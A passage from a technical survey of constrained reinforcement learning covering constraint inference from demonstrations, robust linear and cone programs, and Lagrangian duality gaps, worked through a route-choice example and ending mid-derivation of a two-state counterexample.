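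In a second version of the example, two demonstrators must both randomise evenly between two actions. One values the actions equally, and the other prefers the second action by one unit. No shared penalty explains both demonstrators' behaviour, because it would have to be the same on both actions for the first demonstrator and one unit larger on the second action for the other.

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth view penalties more favourably in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that when the reward is known and the class of cost functions allows any positive rescaling, learning a constraint together with its Lagrange multiplier (the weight that turns a cost into a penalty) reduces to learning one rescaled penalty. Their simpler method matched or outperformed earlier constraint-inference methods on a set of simulated control tasks.

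The two results are compatible because a penalty can work where the agent learned it and still fail elsewhere, as in the detour example in the first section. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an upper bound on the samples needed that is smaller for penalties than for separate cost functions by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ is 0.9. They then tested the learned penalties and cost functions in four new gridworlds, raising the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and doubling the chance of a random move to 10 per cent. Policies using the penalties entered forbidden cells, while those using the cost functions stayed out. For soft constraints, Yue and colleagues can't guarantee safety in a new environment with either method, although larger rewards still can't cancel a separate cost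 function.

### How many demonstrations it takes

Suppose the true rule at the junction is x_A ≤ 0.5. The safe set then has four corners, and the three travellers have demonstrated every corner except the even split between A and B. If a fourth traveller demonstrates that split, the hull becomes the whole safe set and the agent's best reward rises from 8 to 9.

The convergence proof follows the same idea. It assumes that all rewards are linear in the features, that every demonstrator is exactly optimal, and that the agent's reward comes from the same distribution as theirs. A linear reward always has a best policy at a corner of the safe set, so the agent loses reward only if nobody has demonstrated the corner it needs. If P(v) is the probability that a random reward leads to corner v, the probability of a loss after k demonstrations is at most

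Σ_v P(v) (1 − P(v))^k

With N corners, Lindner and colleagues derive that this is below δ once

k ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − δ/N)

For four corners and δ = 0.1, this requires 146 demonstrators, but the bound is loose. Each term in the sum is at most 1/(ek), where e ≈ 2.718, for any value of P(v), so k ≥ N/(eδ) is enough, which reduces the number to 15.

A second convergence result covers imperfect demonstrators, who choose policy π with probability proportional to e^{βJ_r(π)}. Its bound is too large to be useful in practice, requiring almost 10^18 demonstrators with β = 1, four features, four corners and γ = 0.9. The proof also treats a probability density as the probability of hitting a corner exactly, but that probability is zero when policies vary continuously. More demonstrations should still bring the hull closer to the true safe set, but the proof doesn't establish that the agent's loss reaches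 zero after a finite number of them.

The number of corners is the main obstacle in high dimensions. With m true constraints and n features, there are typically on the order of m^⌊n/2⌋ corners, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Twenty constraints on ten features could produce about 3.2 million. In tests on problems with a single state, the number of demonstrations needed rose with the number of features but hardly changed with the number of constraints.

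As demonstrations accumulate, the number of faces on the hull grows in a similar way. CoCoRL limits this growth by repeatedly adding the demonstration farthest from the current hull and stopping when the remaining ones are close to it. If the problem is small enough for linear programming, the planner can also avoid computing the faces by treating the weights λ_i as extra variables.

All this assumes exact feature expectations. In practice the agent averages over L observed trajectories per demonstrator, and it can then guarantee only that expected costs exceed their budgets by no more than some ε. Lindner and colleagues state that this holds with probability at least 1 − δ if

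L > n log(mk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ))

Their proof uses McDiarmid's inequality but doesn't square the range of each trajectory's cost, as the inequality requires. If costs per step are between 0 and 1, a trajectory's total is between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and Hoeffding's inequality gives

L > log(mk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²)

For 200 demonstrators, four features, four constraints, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.5, the published formula gives 775 trajectories per demonstrator and the corrected formula gives 1,937. The agent can avoid the allowance of ε by using a smaller "guaranteed hull", which contains only the points that would be in the hull wherever the true feature expectations lie within their confidence regions. This hull takes a lot of computation in high dimensions, and it may be empty if the regions are large.

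### Tests in gridworlds and traffic

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL in ten-by-ten grids with 20 goal cells and four constraints on how often the agent could enter 10 other cells. They used 100 random seeds in each of three settings: the original task, new goals in the same grid, and a grid without the demonstrators' 20 per cent chance of moving at random. CoCoRL's policies were safe throughout and, with more demonstrations, came close to the highest reward a safe policy could earn.

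Lindner and colleagues compared the method with three versions of IRL and report that none learned safe policies. One version averaged the rewards inferred from each demonstrator, another learned a shared penalty alongside the rewards, and the third learned a shared penalty with the true rewards given. However, a supplementary plot for the original task shows that the two versions without the true rewards did eventually become safe, though they obtained less reward than they could have.

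Another baseline stored the demonstrators' policies and picked the one with the highest reward for the new task. It matched CoCoRL exactly in the first two settings. This follows from the theory, because a linear reward is highest at a corner of the hull and every corner comes from a demonstrator. CoCoRL did better only when the dynamics changed, which made the copied policies unsafe. It planned a new policy and kept its feature expectations inside the hull.

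The second test was a simulated four-way intersection. The constraints allowed speeding on at most 20 per cent of steps, driving too close to another car on 20 per cent, leaving the road on 10 per cent, and collisions on 5 per cent, so a policy could satisfy them and still crash. With about 200 synthetic demonstrations, CoCoRL earned high rewards and satisfied the constraints. It did the same when the demonstrators had only turned left or right and the agent had to go straight on, and when the surrounding drivers became more aggressive. IRL policies usually avoided crashes but violated the speed and distance constraints.

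The driving results need two qualifications. First, when the optimiser found no policy inside the hull, the agent fell back on a controller that stopped before the intersection and earned no reward, which counts as safe. Second, the researchers specified which four features mattered for CoCoRL. If the hull had also included the feature for going straight on, it would have ruled out going straight on, because no demonstrator had done it.

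### What strictness costs and what a posterior adds

With one demonstrator, the hull is a single point, and the agent must reproduce that person's feature expectations exactly. With two demonstrators, the hull is a line segment. Adding similar demonstrators barely enlarges the hull, however many there are.

The result also depends on how the agent groups its data. Of the 25 trips in the first section, 13 used route A, 5 used B, 4 used C and 3 used D. If one traveller with fixed habits made all the trips, and all four route probabilities are features, the agent has to use the routes in the same proportions, which gives an expected reward of 8.12. If 25 travellers who each stick to one route made them, the hull contains every policy, and the agent can take A every time for a reward of 10.

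The hull can exclude policies that are safer than the demonstrations. If every driver speeds between 5 and 15 per cent of the time, a policy that never speeds is outside the hull, because the method does not include the assumption that speeding is bad. A designer who knows that increasing a feature never reduces a cost can fix this by also accepting any policy whose feature expectations are all at or below those of some point in the hull.

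A posterior can use the reward that demonstrators pass up. After three trips by B from one traveller, the agent in the first section was 88 per cent sure that A was forbidden but had little reason to suspect C or D. If a new task made C attractive, the agent could use C at little risk, whereas CoCoRL would confine it to B. A posterior can also allow for demonstrators' mistakes. With CoCoRL, if one demonstrator always breaks the true rule by taking A, the hull includes that policy and the safety guarantee fails, however many others avoid A. But CoCoRL doesn't need a prior, a model of how people choose, or any knowledge of their rewards.

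Known rewards can narrow the set of constraints even without a posterior. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a "feasible cost set", which contains every cost function that explains an optimal demonstrator with the fewest restrictions. An action that would have earned more than the demonstrator's choice must break the constraint, and an unused action that would have earned no more is treated as permitted. For a traveller who always takes B, this forbids A and permits C and D. This gives the agent more options, but it assumes that a route is safe if the traveller had no reward incentive to take it.

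Two more methods rely on known rewards. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use a learned model of the dynamics to generate behaviour that is close to the demonstrations but would have earned more reward. They treat this behaviour as evidence of what the constraint forbids, so nobody has to carry out an unsafe action. In simulated robot control, this gave safer results than earlier methods that learn from a fixed dataset. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, seek a balance between caution and reward rather than strict worst-case safety.

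The most direct successor, *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025), applies the geometry to language models. It describes safe text by a polytope in a model's internal representations, which had up to 4,096 dimensions. Computing a convex hull in that many dimensions is impractical, so the method learns the polytope's faces from examples labelled safe or unsafe, then moves representations that fall outside the polytope back inside. For Llama2-7B, this cut the average success rate of nine attacks from 12.92 to 0.26 per cent, with almost no loss on a general knowledge test. For Qwen2-1.5B, the rate fell only from 27.57 to 11.81 per cent.

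The trained polytope doesn't have CoCoRL's guarantee, because its faces come from a classifier and can enclose unsafe text unlike anything in the training data. It classified between 84 and 91 per cent of held-out examples correctly, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method lacks a rigorous theory.

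## Computing the policy when only the constraints are uncertain

Once the agent has chosen a credible set K, it has to find the policy that earns the most reward while satisfying every hypothesis in K. If it knows the dynamics, this is a linear program in the occupancy measure ρ:

maximise Σ_{s,a} ρ(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to

Σ_{s,a} ρ(s, a) c_h(s, a) ≤ d_h  for every h in K

As in the first section, ρ must also be non-negative and satisfy the flow equations, which require the visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. These conditions don't depend on which hypotheses are in K.

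Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, use the zero-budget version for a household robot. The robot doesn't know which features of the home, such as doors, boxes and carpets, it may change. It assumes it may not change any feature it is unsure about, so the program sets the occupancy to zero in every state where one of these features has changed. They warn that the program can be intractable for large MDPs. It has a variable for every state-action pair, and 20 yes-or-no features give about a million states.

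The junction has only four variables. With a budget of 0.2 and the 99 per cent set (H0, HA, HB and HC), the program is

maximise 10x_A + 8x_B + 6x_C + 3x_D

subject to x_A ≤ 0.2, x_B ≤ 0.2, x_C ≤ 0.2, and x_A + x_B + x_C + x_D = 1

with no negative probabilities. The agent uses the three best routes up to their budgets and takes D for the remaining trips. The probabilities are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and the reward is 2 + 1.6 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 6.0.

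### The price of keeping a hypothesis

Solving a linear program also gives a multiplier for each constraint, which is the rate at which the best reward rises as that constraint's budget rises. If the budget for HA goes from 0.20 to 0.21, the agent can move one trip in a hundred from D to A. Each of those trips earns 7 more, so the multiplier for HA is 7. The multipliers for HB and HC are 5 and 3, because B and C earn 5 and 3 more than D. *Sensitivity of constrained Markov decision processes* uses a linear program in this way to study how the best policy and its cost respond to changes in a constrained MDP.

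A multiplier estimates the reward lost by keeping a hypothesis in the set, but it is exact only for small changes in the budget. The reward is a concave function of the budgets, so each further relaxation of the same size adds the same amount of reward or less. Dropping HA lets the agent raise x_A from 0.2 to 1. At a constant rate of 7 this would gain 5.6, but the actual gain is 4.0 because, once the trips by D run out, the agent replaces trips by C and B, which adds less reward.

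| Hypothesis | Posterior | Multiplier | Reward gained by dropping it | Gain per percentage point of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HA | 0.30 | 7 | 4.0 | 0.13 |
| HB | 0.10 | 5 | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| HC | 0.04 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.30 |

Covering HC gives up the least reward in total but the most reward per unit of probability covered. A designer who wants more reward for the least loss of coverage would drop it first.

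Keeping a hypothesis whose multiplier is zero does not reduce the reward. If the designer drops HB instead, the agent takes A on a fifth of trips and B on the rest, for a reward of 8.4. It no longer uses C or D, so HC no longer limits the reward and the designer can add HD back without reducing it. The resulting set of H0, HA, HC and HD has a mass of 0.90, and it also permitted the best policy for a 90 per cent target under the hard budget.

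### Why there is no duality gap

Lagrangian methods replace the constraints with penalties. For non-negative multipliers λ_h, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − Σ_h λ_h (J_h(π) − d_h)

A policy that satisfies every constraint has a Lagrangian at least as high as its reward, since each bracket is zero or negative. The highest Lagrangian over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the best safe reward, whatever the multipliers. The dual problem looks for the multipliers that make this bound as low as possible. For the junction, the bound is

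max(10 − λ_A, 8 − λ_B, 6 − λ_C, 3) + 0.2(λ_A + λ_B + λ_C)

With multipliers of 7, 5 and 3, all four terms in the maximum equal 3, and the upper bound is 3 + 0.2 × 15 = 6.0. The linear program's safe policy earns exactly 6.0, so no multipliers can give a smaller bound and the duality gap is zero.

*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno et al., 2024) explains why this works whenever there is a single known transition model. (The paper's main result, which concerns uncertain dynamics, has since been withdrawn by its authors, but this argument is standard.) For fixed multipliers, the reward and the costs combine into one adjusted reward, r − Σ_h λ_h c_h, so the agent faces an ordinary MDP. The Lagrangian is linear in both the occupancy measure and the multipliers, so by Sion's minimax theorem, maximising over policies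 and minimising over multipliers give the same value in either order. If the transitions are also uncertain, the worst case for the reward and for each constraint may occur under different transition models, and the costs no longer combine in this way.

The duality gap is also zero in some larger problems. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* proves this for certain MDPs with countably infinite state spaces, and *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves it for constrained reinforcement learning with randomised policies, even though the problem isn't convex in the policy.

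Even when the duality gap is zero, the multipliers also may not be enough to find the policy. With penalties of 7, 5 and 3, every route at the junction has an adjusted reward of 3, so taking A every time maximises the Lagrangian as well as the safe policy does. Slightly higher penalties send every trip to D, and slightly lower ones leave D unused. No fixed penalties make the safe mixture the only best choice. Lindner and colleagues found the same difficulty with learned penalties. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) addresses the limits of learning from weighted rewards, and rules out non-convexity as their cause because the duality gap is zero. The linear program avoids the difficulty by keeping the constraints, which its solution must satisfy.

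An agent can also improve its policy in small steps, without multipliers. In *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) show that one such method, projected subgradient descent, comes close to the lowest possible worst-case cost when only the costs are uncertain and every state has some chance of being the starting state. The agent can therefore use it to search for a policy that satisfies the whole set. They also prove that the corresponding problem can be NP-hard when the transitions are uncertain.

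### Adding hypotheses only when they matter

Few of the hypotheses in a large credible set affect the optimal reward. The flow equations leave |S|(|A| − 1) degrees of freedom in the occupancy measure, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. At most that many constraints determine the optimal value of the linear program. With 100 states and 5 actions, at most 400 hypotheses determine the optimal reward, even if the set contains a million.

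The agent doesn't know in advance which ones they are, but it can find them by constraint generation:

1. Solve the linear program with only a few of the hypotheses.
2. Compute the expected cost of the resulting policy under every hypothesis in K, and find the one whose budget it exceeds by the most.
3. If no hypothesis is violated, stop. Otherwise add that hypothesis to the program and return to step 1.

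Step 2 is cheap because each expected cost is a single weighted sum of the occupancy measure. At the junction, the procedure runs as follows:

| Round | Hypotheses in the program | Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Reward | Most violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | HA, by 0.8 |
| 2 | H0, HA | 0.2, 0.8, 0, 0 | 8.4 | HB, by 0.6 |
| 3 | H0, HA, HB | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0 | 7.2 | HC, by 0.4 |
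| 4 | H0, HA, HB, HC | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 6.0 | none |

The junction is so small that the agent ends up adding every hypothesis that forbids something. In larger problems, it usually stops long before it has added them all.

The reward falls from round to round because each program is stricter than the one before. Every reward before the last is an upper bound on the final answer, and every policy before the last is unsafe under some hypothesis in K. An agent that wants to stop early can lower all the budgets by a small margin at the start, then stop once the largest excess over the lowered budgets is no more than that margin. Based on the multipliers, lowering the three budgets by 0.01 reduces the reward by 15 × 0.01 = 0.15, to 5.85.

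### Infinite sets with a simple shape

If the agent is unsure of continuous quantities, such as the weight of noise or speed in the cost function, the credible set is infinite and the program has infinitely many constraints. For some shapes of set, a short formula replaces all of these constraints.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, developed the general theory for problems whose constraints must hold for every value of the uncertain data. They call the resulting problem the robust counterpart. Varagapriya, Singh and Lisser (2022), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with uncertain costs*, applied the approach to constrained MDPs.

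When the cost is a weighted sum of features and the posterior over the weights w is Gaussian, the natural set is the ellipsoid described earlier, with mean m, covariance matrix V and radius r. Every weight vector in it has the form w = m + r V^{1/2} u, where u has length at most 1. Its expected cost is

w · f(π) = m · f(π) + r u · V^{1/2} f(π)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last product is largest when u points in the same direction as V^{1/2} f(π). The worst-case constraint is therefore

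m · f(π) + r ‖V^{1/2} f(π)‖ ≤ d

The left side is the mean cost plus the radius times a norm. Since f(π) is linear in ρ, the inequality is a second-order cone constraint, and the linear program becomes a second-order cone program. These programs are convex, and standard solvers handle large ones efficiently.

Because of the norm, the agent can lower its worst-case cost by spreading its risks. Suppose routes A and B each have an uncertain cost per trip with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1, with independent errors. The radius of the 95 per cent ellipsoid for two weights is 2.45, so taking A every time has a worst-case cost of 0.3 + 2.45 × 0.1 = 0.545. Splitting the trips evenly between A and B has the same mean cost but a worst case of only 0.473, because the ellipsoid excludes the case where both routes' costs are at their highest. A budget of 0.5 therefore allows the even split but not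 the use of either route alone.

A polytope, which is a set with flat faces, keeps the program linear. Suppose it contains all the weights with Gw ≤ g, where each row of the matrix G and the matching entry of the vector g describe one face. The planner adds a vector of extra variables y ≥ 0 and requires

Gᵀy = f(π)  and  g · y ≤ d

If such a y exists, the policy is within budget for every w in the set, because w · f(π) = (Gw) · y ≤ g · y ≤ d. By linear programming duality, such a y exists whenever the policy is within budget for the whole set. The planner therefore doesn't have to list the corners of the polytope. If each of 20 weights has its own interval, the set has more than a million corners but only 40 faces, so 40 extra variables are enough.

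*Constrained Markov Decision Processes Under Uncertain Running Costs and Transition Probabilities* (Varagapriya, 2024) derives the linear program for polytopes and the second-order cone program for ellipsoids, and adds a semidefinite program for sets described by semidefinite cones. The thesis tests them on the problem of when to replace a deteriorating machine. It also covers random costs where several constraints must hold together with a given probability. In that case, even with a known distribution, Varagapriya could only bound the best value from above and below with two second-order cone programs, whereas the reformulations for a fixed set are exact. Even a fixed set is harder to handle when the transitions are uncertain, and *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) arrives at a nonconvex program with products of unknowns.

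### The worst case can lie between the hypotheses

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also prove that if the data enter the constraints linearly, the robust counterpart is the same for a set as for its convex hull. So a policy that satisfies HA and HB with the same budget also keeps any average of their cost functions within that budget.

This helps to explain why the reward at the junction is so low. If the agent knew which hypothesis in the 99 per cent set was true, it would earn at least 8.4, but it earns only 6.0 because it must satisfy them all. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show that, when the decision set is compact (closed and bounded) and each constraint has its own convex set of possible data, the robust value equals the value under the single worst choice of data. At the junction, this worst case is an average of HA, HB and HC, weighted in proportion to their multipliers:

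(7x_A + 5x_B + 3x_C) / 15 ≤ 0.2

The reward of any policy is 3 + 7x_A + 5x_B + 3x_C, so an agent that faced only this average constraint could earn at most 3 + 3 = 6.0. The average determines the reward even though it is not one of the agent's hypotheses and has no posterior probability.

It doesn't determine the policy. Taking A on three-sevenths of trips and D on the rest also satisfies the averaged constraint and earns 6.0, but it uses A more than twice as often as HA permits.

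### Infinite sets without a formula

Sometimes the cost depends on an uncertain quantity in a complicated way, and the worst case has no simple formula. *Semi-Infinitely Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an underwater drone whose energy use depends on salinity, temperature and currents that it can't observe in advance. Its expected energy use must stay within the battery's capacity for every possible combination of these conditions. The paper calls this a semi-infinitely constrained MDP because it has finitely many variables but a continuum of constraints, one for each point y in a set Y.

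The SI-CRL algorithm applies constraint generation to a continuous set. It solves a linear program with the constraints found so far, searches Y for the point with the largest violation, and adds the corresponding constraint unless the violation is below a tolerance. The search can use random points, or gradient ascent if the excess cost is a concave function of y.

The proof that it stops relies on smoothness. If costs and budgets change only gradually with y, a policy that satisfies the constraint at one point can violate the constraints near that point only slightly. Each new point with a large violation must therefore be some distance from all the earlier ones, and a bounded set has room for only so many of them. For an error of ε, the number of rounds is at most of the order of

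[diam(Y) |S|² |A| / ((1 − γ)ε)]^m

where diam(Y) is the width of the set and m is its dimension. Halving the error multiplies this bound by 4 when m is 2 and by 1,024 when m is 10. Zhang, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that in theory this is no better than laying a fixed grid over Y and imposing the constraint at each grid point.

SI-CRL did much better than a fixed grid of constraints in experiments. One simulated problem was to switch between sewage outfalls so that no location in a region became too polluted. Each location corresponds to a hypothesis, since the limit must hold at all of them. When both methods used nine constraints, SI-CRL's policy had far smaller violations. SI-CRL also took less time to reach a given accuracy, even though it solved many linear programs instead of one, because it needed fewer constraints and could restart from the previous solution after adding each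 one.

SI-CRL can also estimate the dynamics from data. The number of samples it needs doesn't depend on Y, because the agent is given how cost depends on y and has to learn only the transitions. However, the algorithm plans with the most favourable transition model consistent with the data, and it guarantees only that, with high probability, costs exceed their budgets by no more than ε. A designer who needs costs to stay within budget would have to lower the budgets beforehand.

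For problems too large for a linear program, Zhang, Peng and colleagues propose SI-CPO, which trains a parametrised policy such as a neural network. At each step it looks for the worst violation. If this is within tolerance, it adjusts the policy to increase the reward, and otherwise to reduce the violated cost. They tested a version of it on a simulated ship that had to reach its destination without polluting any place too much, with stricter limits near a protected site. This version found a safe and efficient route, while training with a fixed grid of 1,000 constraints didn't find a safe one. Each step took about as long with the grid (11.8 seconds) as with their method (11.4 seconds). The theoretical guarantee covers the average reward over the steps within tolerance, and it includes an error term for policies the network can't represent.

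### Conditions for strong duality

For a finite credible set and a finite MDP, the duality gap is zero as long as some policy satisfies all the constraints. If the credible set is infinite, the set of occupancy measures must be compact, as it always is in a finite MDP with γ below 1. The credible set should also be compact, and costs and budgets should vary continuously over it, so that a worst hypothesis exists.

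Under these conditions there is no gap, but the best multipliers might be infinite. Strict feasibility, also known as Slater's condition, prevents this. It requires a policy that satisfies every constraint with some margin to spare. If a policy π₀ has a margin of at least ξ under every hypothesis, and J* is the best safe reward, then

Σ_h λ_h ≤ (J* − J_r(π₀)) / ξ

At the junction, always taking D earns 3 and has a margin of 0.2 under HA, HB and HC. The multipliers can therefore add up to at most (6 − 3)/0.2 = 15, and their actual sum is 15.

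A hard budget of 0 leaves no margin. The agent must take D every time, for a reward of 3, and any multipliers of at least 7, 5 and 3 solve the dual problem. A heavy penalty can therefore enforce a hard constraint without careful tuning, an option Zhang, Durfee and Singh mention for their household robot. With the soft budget, only the exact values solve the dual.

Without a margin, a tiny increase in uncertainty can also change the answer completely. Under the hard budget, D is acceptable because its cost is exactly zero for every hypothesis in the set. If the agent adds a hypothesis that gives D a cost of 0.001, no acceptable policy is left. With a budget of 0.2, the same addition would make no difference. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give a similar example with one variable, in which any error, however small, moves the best value from −1 to 0. They also prove that when there is a margin, a small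 error changes the best value at most in proportion to the error's size.

### Deterministic policies and neural networks

All these results assume that the agent may randomise, which some designers would rather avoid. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that random treatment choices would be hard to explain to doctors.

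If the designer allows only deterministic policies, the agent at the junction must pick one of the four routes and take it every time. A, B and C each exceed a budget of 0.2 under one of the hypotheses, so only D is allowed, and the best reward drops from 6.0 to 3.

The dual value is still 6.0. For fixed multipliers the agent faces an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic policy as good as any randomised one, so the highest Lagrangian is the same whether or not the agent may randomise. The duality gap is now 3, even though the agent knows the dynamics exactly. A Lagrangian method would return a value of 6.0, which no permitted policy can safely achieve.

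The gap appears because the occupancy measures of deterministic policies are separate points. The dual problem in effect also allows the points between them, so its value is that of a mixture of policies. An agent that is allowed to use such a mixture, by picking a deterministic policy at random at the start of each episode, can still earn the full 6.0.

In a larger MDP, the agent may lose less by not randomising. The simplex method's solution to the linear program randomises in at most as many states as there are binding constraints. With 1,000 states and three binding constraints, for example, the policy is deterministic in at least 997 states. Finding the best fully deterministic policy is still NP-hard, but *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* gives an algorithm that finds a near-optimal one in time polynomial in the problem size and the accuracy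 required.

With continuous states, the gap can disappear. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves this under a non-atomicity assumption, which roughly means that no single state has positive probability. The state can then replace a random number generator. If the agent arrives at the junction at a random time in the hour, it can take A during the first 12 minutes, B during the next 12, C during the next 12 and D during the last 24. This policy is deterministic, but it uses the four routes in the right proportions.

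A neural network also restricts the policies available to an agent, so a Lagrangian method can go wrong in the same way. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* concludes that using a parametrised policy loses almost nothing, but this depends on the network being able to approximate any randomised policy closely. A network that outputs action probabilities can represent the safe mixture at the junction exactly, but a network of any size that outputs a single action can't.

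Lagrangian training usually alternates between improving the policy for the current multipliers and raising the multiplier of any constraint that is over budget. At the junction, a network that outputs one action would never converge. It would take A until the penalty made another route better, then keep switching as the multipliers rose and fell. With small steps, the shares of training time spent on the four routes would approach 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, so the training averages would look safe. But the policy saved at the end would take the same route every time, and it would be safe only if that route were D.

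One remedy is to save many snapshots of the network during training and draw one at random for each episode. The average cost over episodes then approaches the soft budget. The mixture doesn't help with a hard budget, since every snapshot would have to be safe on its own.

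## Why strong duality fails when the dynamics are uncertain too

An agent that has to infer its constraints often has to learn its transition model from data as well. It then plans for two sets at once: the credible set K of constraint hypotheses, and an uncertainty set 𝒫 of transition models. If J_r(π, P) and J_h(π, P) are the reward and cost of policy π under model P, the agent solves

maximise min_{P ∈ 𝒫} J_r(π, P)

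subject to max_{P ∈ 𝒫} J_h(π, P) ≤ d_h for every h in K

The reward and each constraint may have different worst models. If K contains the true constraint with probability 0.90 and 𝒫 contains the true model with probability 0.95, both sets contain the truth with probability at least 0.85.

At the junction, suppose roadworks divert some of the trips that start on route C onto route A. The agent knows only that the share is between 0 and 30 per cent. A diverted trip earns 10 instead of 6, so the worst case for the reward is that no trips are diverted. If A is forbidden, the worst case for the cost is that 30 per cent are diverted. With a budget of 0.2 and the 95 per cent set (H0, HA and HB), the constraint for HA becomes x_A + 0.3x_C ≤ 0.2. The best policy no longer uses route A. It sends 20 per cent of trips by B, two-thirds by C and the rest by D, and its reward falls from 7.2 to 6.0.

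There is still no duality gap here. With only one decision, the cost under each model is linear in the route probabilities. The maximum of several linear functions is convex and the minimum is concave, so the agent's problem is convex. A gap can arise when one decision follows another.

### Rectangular uncertainty sets

Most work on robust MDPs assumes that the uncertainty set is rectangular. It is (s, a)-rectangular if the transition probabilities for each state-action pair have their own set 𝒫_{s,a}, and 𝒫 contains every combination of choices from these sets:

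𝒫 = ⊗_{s,a} 𝒫_{s,a}

Petrik and Russell's separate balls around each state-action pair form a set of this kind. A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, lets the probabilities for different actions in the same state depend on one another, but not the probabilities for different states.

A rectangular set makes the worst case easy to compute. An imaginary opponent, usually called the adversary, can pick the worst probabilities for each pair without affecting its options elsewhere. The worst-case value of a stationary policy under an (s, a)-rectangular set therefore satisfies a version of the usual Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that follow it:

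V(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ min_{p ∈ 𝒫_{s,a}} Σ_{s′} p(s′) V(s′) ]

For costs, the minimum becomes a maximum. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) point out in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* that without rectangularity, finding the best robust policy is NP-hard even when there are no constraints.

Rectangularity makes the uncertainty set less realistic. If rain slows every road, a slow road in the north is evidence of slow roads in the south, but a rectangular set also includes models in which only the agent's chosen roads are slow. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) describes the resulting policies as very conservative, particularly when the set is large.

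### Where the usual proof breaks

When the dynamics are known, strong duality holds because the reward and all the costs are linear in the same occupancy measure, and the possible measures form a convex set.

When the dynamics are uncertain, a policy has a different occupancy measure for each model in 𝒫. Its worst-case reward and worst-case cost come from different measures. The agent can no longer choose a single occupancy measure ρ and compute both values from it, so the Lagrangian no longer reduces to an ordinary MDP with one adjusted reward.

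Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that the convexity can fail too, even for the reward alone. They define a policy's robust visitation distribution as its occupancy measure under the model that is worst for its reward, and they give a three-state example in which the set of these distributions is not convex.

From state 1, action a leads to state 2 and earns nothing, while action b leads to state 3 and earns 2. States 2 and 3 both lead back to state 1 and earn 1. At every step, with a small probability, the adversary can move the agent to any state, and it picks the one with the lowest value. That is state 1 if the agent always chooses a, and either state 2 or state 3, which have equal value, if the agent always chooses b.

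An average of these two agents' distributions therefore includes forced moves both to state 1 and to the other states. A single policy that mixes a and b can't reproduce this. Unless it chooses each action exactly half the time, either state 1 is strictly worse than states 2 and 3 or the reverse, and every forced move goes to whichever is worse.

This removes a step from the usual proof, but strong duality could still have held for some other reason. Wang and colleagues concluded only that it might fail.

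### A two-state counterexample

In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) settled the question with an abstract example that has two states and two actions. We can read it as a machine that is either in production or under inspection. Each step in production earns 1. During production, the agent can either keep the machine working or request an inspection. A request succeeds with a probability m that the agent knows only to be between 0.25 and 0.75. After one step of inspection, the machine always returns to production. The discount factor is 0.5, so the total discounted time is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

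The constraint sets a minimum expected discounted inspection time. The published calculation sets this minimum at 1 and reports a duality gap of 21/22, but no policy can guarantee more than 2/9, so that version of the problem has no solution. The formulas are sound, and a minimum of 0.1 gives a valid counterexample. This is equivalent to a budget of 1.9, where each step in production uses 1.

The reward and the cost now both equal time in production. If the agent knew m, it would spend 1.9 units of time in production and earn 1.9. When m is uncertain, frequent successes are worst for the reward because they take the machine out of production, whereas rare successes are worst for the constraint.

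Let x be the probability that the machine requests an inspection at each step in production. For a given m,

production time = 4 / (2 + xm)  and  inspection time = 2xm / (2 + xm)

The worst-case reward uses m = 0.75 and the worst-case inspection time uses m = 0.25:

R(x) = 16 / (8 + 3x)  and  U(x) = 2x / (8 + x)

The requirement U(x) ≥ 0.1 means x must be at least 8/19, or about 0.42. More requests only reduce the reward, so the best stationary policy sets x = 8/19 and earns 19/11 ≈ 1.727 in the worst case.

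For the dual problem, the Lagrangian with multiplier λ is

L(x, λ) = R(x) + λ (U(x) − 0.1)

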